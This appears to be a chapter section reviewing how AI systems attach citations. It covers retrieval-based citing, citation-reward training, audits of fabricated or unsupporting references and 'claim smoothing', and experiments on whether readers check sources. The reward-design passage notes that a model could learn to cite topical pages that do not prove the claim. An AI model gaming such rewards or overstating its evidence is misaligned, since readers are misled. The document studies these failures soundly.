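Some systems add citations to text that already exists. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches the web for evidence for any language model's output and attaches what it finds. The system then edits the parts that the evidence doesn't support, while keeping as much of the original as possible. It works without retraining the model that wrote the text, and needs only an ordinary search engine, a large language model and a handful of examples. *RARR* reports that the text became significantly more attributable and that far more of the original survived than with earlier editing systems.

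The sources exist, because a search found them. But citations on unedited sentences cannot be faithful in the sense defined earlier, since the model wrote those sentences before the system fetched the sources. The search may also favour sources that agree with the draft. If a draft wrongly states that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1868, a search for those words could find a travel blog with the same mistake and miss the harbour authority's page. A checker who treats the blog as independent confirmation would be worse off than one who had no citation and searched for the opening date.

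### Interfaces that return exact passages

Developers of commercial models have built exact quotation into their products. Anthropic's Citations feature for its Claude models splits a customer's documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. The model's answer refers to particular sentences. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the software extracts the quoted text from the document, which guarantees that each citation points to a real place in a document the customer supplied. Simon Willison, who writes about software, compares this to "deterministic quoting", Matt Yeung's term for copying quotations without letting a model rewrite them.

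Willison also describes such quotations as a form of fact-checking that gives fairly robust protection against hallucinated details, but this protection depends on someone reading them. The feature guarantees the quotation and its location, but not the claim above it. For example, it could display the exact sentence "Building work began in 1868" beneath a claim that the lighthouse opened that year. A reader can spot this mismatch in seconds, much faster than by searching a long linked page, but the software will not detect it.

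The feature also does not guarantee that every claim has a citation. In an example where the model fills in a list of named fields, Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. A customer's documents may also contain hallucinations, which the feature can quote accurately, such as an invented case cited in a brief that a lawyer uploads. Anthropic reports that, in its own evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotations than a model that had only been told to cite.

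### Training with citation rewards

Work from 2025 and 2026 has returned to training models to cite, often with programs in place of human raters. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for deep research agents that extracts the claims from a report and asks a language model to judge their citations. It has three parts:

- The format score is the share of cited sources that exist in the agent's store of search results.
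- The recall score for a claim is 1 if its sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it needs none and 0 otherwise.
- The precision score for a claim with citations is 1 if the cited text is relevant to it and 0 if not.

In the lighthouse answer from the previous section, all five sources exist, so the format score is 1. If the model added a sixth, invented source, the score would fall to 5/6. A judge would probably give the sentence about Anna Voss's medal 0.5 for recall and 1 for precision, because the cited page is relevant but doesn't mention a medal. That citation fails both sets of rules in the previous section. A model could therefore learn to cite pages on the right topic whether or not they prove the claim.

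The judge's instructions matter just as much. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines two scores:

citation reward = 0.6 × content score + 0.4 × format score

Perfectly formatted citations therefore earn 0.4 even if their content score is zero. The judge's prompt defines a statement as fully supported when the source supports "most information" in it, and partly supported when a small portion is missing or contradicted. A sentence with four correct details and one wrong dose could fit either description. Like GopherCite's raters, the judge also can't take account of evidence left out of the citations, because it sees only the snippets that the agent cited. Researchers have done little testing of such judges on citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* found two uses of RAG-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on matters such as fine-grained citation, abstention and conflicting sources.

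Other projects avoid a judge by using cases where the right citation is known. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to read a passage from a published paper and find the work that its author cited. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, with up to five actions per attempt. Each attempt earns an all-or-nothing reward, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. To exclude fabricated references, the final choice must be a paper that the model retrieved and that appears in the Semantic Scholar index. But the published author's choice is only a proxy for a good citation, since another paper might support the passage equally well and authors sometimes cite the wrong work.

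*MCite-RL* (2026) does something similar for images, where the model must mark the region that contains the evidence. The reward for its final citation is the area shared by the marked and correct regions, divided by the total area they cover. If the answer is in a table that fills a twentieth of a page, citing the whole page earns a reward of only 0.05. This favours the short, precise citations that saved time in the evidence-first experiment, but someone must first mark the correct region.

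*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) examines the earlier decision of whether a sentence should have a citation at all. The researchers sorted 5,192 Wikipedia sentences into eight categories by content and asked people which sentence in a pair they would rather see cited. On average, the models' choices matched the human ones only a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Models too often chose sentences carrying Wikipedia's "Citation needed" label, perhaps because they had learned to associate those words with citations. They too seldom chose sentences containing numbers or people's names. Both people and models gave medical statements the highest priority.

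The researchers then trained models on the human choices with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred option in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. Agreement with the human choices improved by 5.76% on average, and small models improved most. This is useful because claims with numbers or names are some of the easiest to check, but a missing citation leaves the reader without a starting point. The study measured only models' preferences for citation placement. It did not test whether better placement helps readers complete tasks or judge how far to trust an answer.

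## How often citations fail in systems people use

A language model that writes from memory can invent a reference, while one that searches the web usually links to a real page, though the page may not support the claim. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to. Later studies cover newer models and longer reports, but they count different things.

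### Fabricated references from models that write from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercially available models for important papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Without access to search, the models produced 69,557 citations, which a program looked up in three databases of scholarly works. It scored each citation out of 100 on how closely it resembled the best-matching record, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. A citation counted as real if it scored at least 80.

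By this rule, 41.7% of the citations were hallucinated. The rate ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But the rule can also reject citations with small mistakes, even when the papers are real. If a model gets the authors and year right but changes two words of an eight-word title, the two versions of the title share six of ten distinct words. The title then earns 36 points and the reference scores 76, just short of a match. A reference with the exact title and year but entirely wrong authors would score 80 and pass.

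Naser recalculated the rates with a threshold of 65, which lowers the overall rate to 17.4% and the range across models to 9.3–23.8%. This lower threshold is probably more accurate, because when GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 of them. It found only 8 of 75 that had scored below 65. If those proportions hold for the whole set, the models invented about 17% of their references, though this estimate depends on another language model's judgments.

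Even so, the overall figures probably understate how often models invent references from memory. The strict rule rejected 55.0% of references when the prompt asked for foundational work and 74.1% when it asked for recent work. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so the total must include citations from other prompts, probably ones that gave the models a list of real papers and told them to choose five.

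Naser's explanation is that models reproduce a reference more accurately when the work appears often in their training text. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some came out after the training text was collected. The differences between fields fit this account: 26.6% of references failed the strict rule in artificial intelligence, where much of the literature is free online, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where many journals require a subscription. The references that did match were also unusually well cited, with a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. The same pattern would also follow from Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that seldom appear in training text. Models are therefore least dependable for recent or obscure papers, which are also the ones readers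 are least likely to know already.

Invented references vary more between models than real ones do. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a record, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. Keeping only the titles that models agree on would remove most invented references, but also many lesser-known real papers.

Naser's conclusion that requests for references cause all the fabrication goes too far. It is based on 3,030 answers in which models produced no citations, but the prompts for those answers told the models not to cite anything. The results therefore do not show what a model does when the user neither asks for citations nor forbids them.

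Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, examined how the wording of a request affects the result. They put 144 research questions to four models under five sets of instructions and collected 17,443 citations. Their program gave each reference a similar score from 0 to 1, but sorted the references into three groups: existing (at least 0.85), fabricated (below 0.60) and unresolved (anything between). The table gives the share of references that the program classed as existing.

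| Model | Ordinary request | Recent years only | Survey of the field | All constraints together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The remaining set of instructions, not to claim access to training documents, made less difference. Limiting the request to recent years worsened the results more than any other single instruction. At most 2.7% of the references had a date outside the permitted years, so an editor who checked only dates and formatting would have found almost nothing wrong.

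Across the 20 combinations of model and instructions, the program labelled 15.7% to 54.7% of references as fabricated and 36% to 61% as unresolved. The researchers looked up 35 of the unresolved references by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, but could not settle the other 15. If the rest of the unresolved references divide in the same way, the fabricated share rises to between 33% and 75%.

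Both studies found that requests for recent work produced the most failures, but their overall failure rates differ widely. If Zhao and colleagues had counted every unconfirmed reference as a hallucination, as Naser did under the strict rule, their rates would have ranged from 52.5% to 99.9%. The models Zhao and colleagues tested were also older, and two of them were small. Neither study included the largest models of 2026 or allowed a model to search, so the results apply to chatbots that answer from memory.

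### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

Once a model can search, most of its links work. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program then paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and applied three tests:

- The link works if it leads to a page that the program can read.
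- The page is relevant if a language model judges that it covers the same topic as the claim.
- The page supports the claim if a language model finds the same facts, numbers and dates there. The claim fails if the page contradicts it or leaves it out, or if the judge is uncertain.

These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
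| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks one of these links will nearly always reach a page, usually on the right subject. The citation would look sound at a glance, and the reader would find the problem only by looking for the particular fact.

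The scoring may exaggerate the problem. The program checked each citation separately, so two pages that jointly support a sentence could both fail. In the earlier lighthouse example, all three citations for the sentence that gives the date and height would fail. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it only for the last one. The paper describes 130 queries, but the comparison may have used only 30 per model, because the share of queries on which each model produced a valid cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

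In another experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed how many times a model could use its search tools. With a limit of 2 uses, cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims. This fell to 45.9% with a limit of 10, 37.2% with 100 and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell more gradually, from 80.0% with a limit of 2 to 57.9% with 150. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant.

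Their explanation is that a model spreads its attention more thinly as it gathers more pages, so it is more likely to mix up facts or credit them to the wrong source. The result is consistent with this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. A model that can search 150 times may also write a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support than general ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask for the same claims at each search depth.

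### Where a research pipeline loses its sources

Many deep research agents split the work among several programs that each use a language model. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A fact or its source can be lost at each handover.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. They started with sentences in the final report that lacked adequate citations and worked backwards. At each stage, they compared a program's output only with the material it had received. If the output was faithful and properly cited, they moved to the previous stage, and otherwise they blamed the program in front of them. They sorted the errors into four types, which a report on the Port Ellery lighthouse can illustrate:

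- Hallucination. The notes say that the lighthouse opened in 1871, and the report says 1868.
- Reliance on uncited input. The notes give the height without a source, and the report repeats it.
- Uncited output. The notes cite a page for the opening date, and the report leaves out the citation.
- Insufficient citations. A sentence combines facts from two pages in the notes, and the report cites only one.

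On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's.

The three systems also failed in different ways. Hallucinations accounted for about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and nearly all the others were problems with citations. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader cannot open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often an exact statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. A low recall score can therefore mean that a system failed to cite its sources properly or that it hallucinated. The reader cannot verify the sentence in either case, but it is much more likely to be false if the system hallucinated it.

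Programs that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences in its single-page summaries. In AI-Q, the error rate was 3.8% for extracts copied from single pages and 62.0% for summaries that combined several pages. Model quality also matters. TrajectoryKit, which used a small open model throughout, made mistakes in 14.9% of the sentences in its single-page summaries.

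Hirsch and colleagues used these results to make two changes to AI-Q, each tested in its own version. In one, the orchestrator received extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they instructed it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, and overall report quality stayed about the same. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The gain in recall is modest compared with the standard errors, which were three to four percentage points for each figure. A language model made the judgements behind these figures, and it chose the same label as human annotators for 38 of 50 sentences.

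### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

A claim can cite a real source that supports it and still mislead if the report leaves out other evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) calls this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One report in the study claimed that three techniques for making large models cheaper to run would together prevent long delays. The sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but none of them tested all three together.

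To measure smoothing, the researchers had one language model extract the main conclusions from each report. Two other agents searched every document the report cited, one for evidence supporting each conclusion and the other for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. The system grouped this evidence by topic, and GPT-5 then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more meant the smoothing was serious enough to mislead a reader.

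They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The largest set contained 65 questions about AI research, with these results:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
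| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Scoring smoothing is partly a matter of judgement. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. One of them gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the automatic judge had scored 3 or more, so the table probably overstates the problem. The ranking may also be biased, because the judge and the two systems with the least smoothing all came from OpenAI, and language models sometimes favour text that resembles their own.

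Singha Roy and colleagues suspected that agents smooth claims partly because they do not read their sources. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and opened 19% of the documents it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2%. A snippet may contain a paper's main finding but leave out the paragraph that qualifies it.

They tested this by generating the reports again under different conditions. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

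| Condition | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Full text or instructions alone helped somewhat, but together they more than halved the share of misleading conclusions. Reports written from full documents were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, so the improvement did not come from shorter reports. Better reading does not entirely solve the problem, because a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's conclusions still scored 3 or more.

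This result is compatible with the finding that deeper search makes citations worse, because Onweller and colleagues let models look for more pages, whereas Singha Roy and colleagues gave them more of each page they had already chosen. An agent that reads ten papers in full may write a better report than one that skims snippets from a hundred. The smoothing study also found little sign that using many sources is harmful in itself. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but the relationship almost disappeared when the researchers compared reports from the same system.

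Citation precision and recall would miss much of this problem, because they test a sentence only against the sources attached to it. A checker would have to look for contrary evidence in the report's other sources, which takes far longer than confirming that one page contains one fact.

### Audits by lawyers and journalists

Legal research tools were an early test of whether retrieval from a trusted collection prevents hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. A link to a genuine case therefore did not guarantee that the case supported the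 answer. These figures describe products from 2024 and are weak evidence of their present accuracy.

In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation. They chose excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers, using only passages for which a Google search returned the article in the first three results. They then asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered wrongly more than 60% of the time. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Few people use a chatbot to trace quotations, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary questions about the news.

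The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a larger audit with the BBC, using the kind of question that people do ask. The EBU published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to these questions, and more than 3,000 including answers to the broadcasters' additional local questions.

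The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a viewpoint that the cited source did not contain). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. A sourcing issue could be a citation that did not support the claim, an answer with no sources, or a reference that the journalist could not verify.

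| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the averages considerably. Among the other assistants' answers, about 34% had a significant issue and 18% had a serious sourcing problem. The rate of serious accuracy errors varied much less, from 18% to 22% across all the assistants.

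The journalists found that several assistants still named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death, and ChatGPT cited an irrelevant Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Perplexity included three direct quotations in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, and the BBC found that it had altered or invented all of them. Of the 1,053 answers in the main set that contained direct quotations, 12% had serious problems with the accuracy of those quotations.

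Journalists can recognise missing context and misleading emphasis more readily than an automatic test. But public broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI assistants may draw readers away from their websites. The request for a particular broadcaster's material may also have led an assistant to use a weak source when a better one was available elsewhere.

### Why the rates do not fit on one scale

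It would be wrong to conclude that citations have got worse because the EBU reported a failure rate of 45% in 2025 and Naser reported one of 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026. The first is a share of answers and the second a share of references. If each claim in a report fails independently with probability p, the chance that a report with n claims contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of containing at least one error. The system's developer could therefore truthfully advertise that 95% of its claims are sound, while an auditor finds that most of its reports contain an error. Real failures tend to cluster in the same reports, which would lower the share of reports with an error, but that share would still be much higher than 5%.

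The choice of questions also affects the results. In the EBU study, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants were the same, but the first question concerned a changing and disputed subject, while the second had a short, settled answer. Results can shift even between samples from the same benchmark. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7% on the 20 questions that Hirsch and colleagues used to trace errors and 64.5% on the 50 they used to test improvements.

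Judges also applied different standards. A journalist could overlook a trivial error and call an error "significant" only if it would mislead a reader, whereas Onweller's automatic judge failed any claim it could not confirm on the cited page. Naser's program looked for a matching record but did not check whether the paper supported the claim, so a system could get a perfect score even if every citation was irrelevant.

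Finally, the studies tested models of different ages. Zhao's sample includes GPT-4o, released in 2024, while the smoothing study covers Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. A difference between their results could come from the models, the task or the scoring, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

### What has improved

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, because the researchers gave older and newer systems the same task and scored them the same way. The BBC also repeated its audit after six months, with small changes in method. The figures below are failure rates.

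| Study and measure | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Naser: references without a match, strict rule | GPT-4o-mini, 45.3% | GPT-5-mini, 11.4% |
| Naser: references without a match, looser rule | GPT-4o-mini, 16.7% | GPT-5-mini, 9.3% |
| Naser: references without a match, strict rule | Claude Haiku 3.5, 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8% |
| Naser: references without a match, looser rule | Claude Haiku 3.5, 19.2% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.8% |
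| Onweller and colleagues: claims that the cited page does not support | GPT-5.2, 41.2% | GPT-5.4, 52.3% |
| Onweller and colleagues: claims that the cited page does not support | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 48.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41.3% |
| Onweller and colleagues: claims that the cited page does not support | Claude Opus 4.5, 23.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 45.8% |
| EBU, BBC answers only: any significant issue | Four assistants in December 2024, 51% | The same assistants in May and June 2025, 37% |

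Newer models did not consistently cite better. GPT-5-mini improved on GPT-4o-mini under both of Naser's rules, though by much less under the looser one. It also wrote fewer than half as many references, possibly because it left out those it was likely to get wrong. Claude Haiku got worse. Of the three pairs of older and newer models in Onweller's study, only Claude Sonnet improved. That study appears to have used 30 queries per model, so chance may explain some of the differences.

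The BBC's results are the best evidence of progress in products the public uses. The BBC compared 362 answers from the first round with 237 from the second. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so if paid versions are better, the table understates the improvement. Most of the gain came from measures other than accuracy. Serious problems with context fell from 22% to 13% of answers, and failures to separate fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%. Serious problems with accuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, with no improvement for ChatGPT or Perplexity. Copilot's rate of serious sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's remained at about 47%.

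The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 13 in the BBC's first round to one in the second. Across all the broadcasters, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU warns that an assistant that always answers will sometimes do so without enough information, and that a confident tone makes the errors harder for readers to notice.

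## Whether readers check the citations they are given

Readers usually have to open and read a cited source to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Surveys and experiments suggest that people check the sources for a minority of the answers they read, and that citations can make an answer more convincing to people who never check them.

### What people say they do

In its 2026 annual survey of news audiences, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source from AI chatbots, search engines and social media. The table shows the share who answered "always" or "often". The figures for all respondents come from the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and those for users from its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*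 (2026).

| Starting point | All respondents | People who use it for news |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

The 4% is low mainly because few people get news from chatbots. Only 9% of respondents did, and 42% of 9% is just under 4%. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the report, makes the same point in an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Readers could easily miss this in the summary at the top of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, which sets the 4% beside the 44% of chatbot users who trust news from chatbots, as though both figures described the same people.

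Among users, chatbots are roughly level with search engines. The Reuters Institute advises caution in comparing them, because people who get news from chatbots follow the news unusually closely. It also warns that respondents may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. The question covered only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the AI summaries above search results.

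Many clicks on citations are made for reasons other than checking facts. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, while The Decoder reports that 44% wanted to verify the facts and 43% wanted to find out about the source. A person who "often" clicks may also open only one link in an answer that has ten. The survey therefore gives no estimate of c, which in the first section's formula is the share of errors that anyone checks.

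British figures are lower in an Ipsos survey for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which Reeves describes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). Of ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat. These are stated intentions, and the AOP's members lose income when readers do not click.

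Website traffic counts don't rely on readers' memories, but they don't show how many readers saw a citation and ignored it. According to the Reuters Institute, the analytics company Chartbeat recorded a 33% fall in Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites between November 2024 and November 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who named search as their main route to online news held steady among older respondents and fell by three percentage points among those under 35. So people's accounts of their habits can miss a large change in clicks.

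### An experiment that logged checks

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment in March 2024 that recorded whether participants checked citations and how much they trusted the answers. They recruited 303 people online and asked each to type ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and a program cut each one to three sentences. Answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

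Some participants received "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer and did not necessarily support it. Others received random citations from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about mortgages. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations rated their trust significantly higher than the group without, but five citations did not raise it significantly more than one.

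Participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Ding and colleagues counted this as a check, but hovering showed only the source's address, so participants probably read sources for far fewer answers. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one. Of those shown five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. Some of that difference may come from accidental mouse movements, because a mouse is more likely to pass over a row of five numbers than a single one.

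People tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this correlation as a sign that people checked the answers they already doubted, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. But seeing an unimpressive address in the citation may also have lowered the rating. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants to check.

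### Whether random citations are better than none

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence about random citations is weak. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, answers with valid citations scored 0.394 points higher on trust than answers with none, and 0.268 points higher than answers with random citations. This implies that random citations scored 0.126 points higher than none, but the researchers did not test whether that difference differs from zero. They directly compared random citations with none only for random citations that participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

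It is also unclear why answers with random citations got lower ratings than answers with valid ones, since the citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them. Participants checked roughly one answer in ten, so each check would have had to lower the rating by about 2.7 points to produce the whole gap of 0.268 points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so without the check they would have averaged more than 10, the top of the scale. The checks did not seem to reduce trust in later answers either.

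The gap between valid and random citations could plausibly be due to chance, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if ten different people had given them. If we assume that ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, times as large. The advantage of valid citations over none would still be significant, but the gap between valid and random citations would not.

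### Links that raise trust when they are faulty

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in March and April 2024. Their 4,927 participants matched the US population in gender and ethnicity and roughly in age. Each read answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. The text came from Google's AI summaries and was the same for everyone, but the presentation varied. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with clickable references. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy on a seven-point scale, and whether they would share it with a friend.

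References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects are small, with the gain in trust equal to 1.5% of the scale's range. They are also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treated each person's nine ratings as independent. By that method, chance alone would produce a gain in trust this large less than once in a thousand experiments. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled participants among the groups 500 times, differences as large as the real ones appeared 3% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. References had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on those who had not worked in technology.

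Li and Aral tested faulty references by changing one link in three of the nine answers that each person in the reference group saw. The changed link was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower for these answers and willingness to share was 0.01 points lower, and neither difference was significant. This is good evidence that one bad link among several reduces trust in an answer very little. The other references stayed intact, so the test doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

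Li and Aral left two of Google's original answers out of this comparison because they already contained errors. One listed higher public spending and lower taxes among government policies to fight inflation, though these are policies against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". That title alone would have made an attentive reader suspicious, but references significantly raised trust in the answer, which they did for only three of the nine subjects.

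The experiment offers little evidence on how often people opened the links, because the software counted every click on a page, including those needed to fill in the ratings. Pages with references received 0.33 more clicks than pages without. If all the extra clicks were on links, people would have opened about one link for every three answers. But another group, who read an introduction to AI search and saw no references, made 0.44 fewer clicks per page than the group with plain answers, so differences of this size can arise for other reasons. People with references also spent about six seconds longer on each page, mostly on the first few answers, but those whose first answer had a faulty link trusted that answer no less than the others did.

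### Colours that mark doubtful claims

Li and Aral also tried to warn readers directly. For a group of 817 people, they removed the references and highlighted statements in green if there was supporting evidence online and in orange if other sources disagreed. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

Highlighting had a larger effect than references did, lowering trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both orange and green. If the two versions were about equally common, people trusted answers with both colours about as much as plain ones, and nearly all of the loss of trust came from orange-only answers. This casts doubt on the abstract's claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, especially as no answer had only green.

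Lower trust may have been appropriate, since orange indicated claims that other sources disputed. But the warning did not make people read more carefully. Those who saw it spent five seconds less on each page than those who saw plain text, and they had no references to check.

### When researchers decide to check

The participants in these experiments had little reason to care whether an answer was right. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers who did have a reason, because they were using a language model for a task from their own work. Each worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, then answered questions about it. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They knew the study was about how they looked for information, but not that it was about verification.

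How much people checked depended on what they were looking for. Those searching for literature checked closely whether the suggested sources were relevant and credible. Those looking for ideas were often less strict, and one remarked, "It's the idea that counts". Six people postponed checking until they needed to use the information in a paper, a thesis or other work. That can save effort, because many answers are never used in such work, but a half-hour session cannot show whether they remembered to check later.

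Researchers often began to doubt an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. Other triggers were a bold claim with no reference, a summary that didn't sound like the paper's authors, and a list in which the model had merged two items. Some people grew suspicious when an answer listed far more sources than it cited in the text.

Researchers checked parts of a summary when they knew the paper, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. Errors are therefore most likely to be missed when the reader is least able to notice them. Several researchers insisted on checking regardless of how well they knew the subject. A successful check could also make people less careful. One participant confirmed a quotation and then accepted the next two without checking them.

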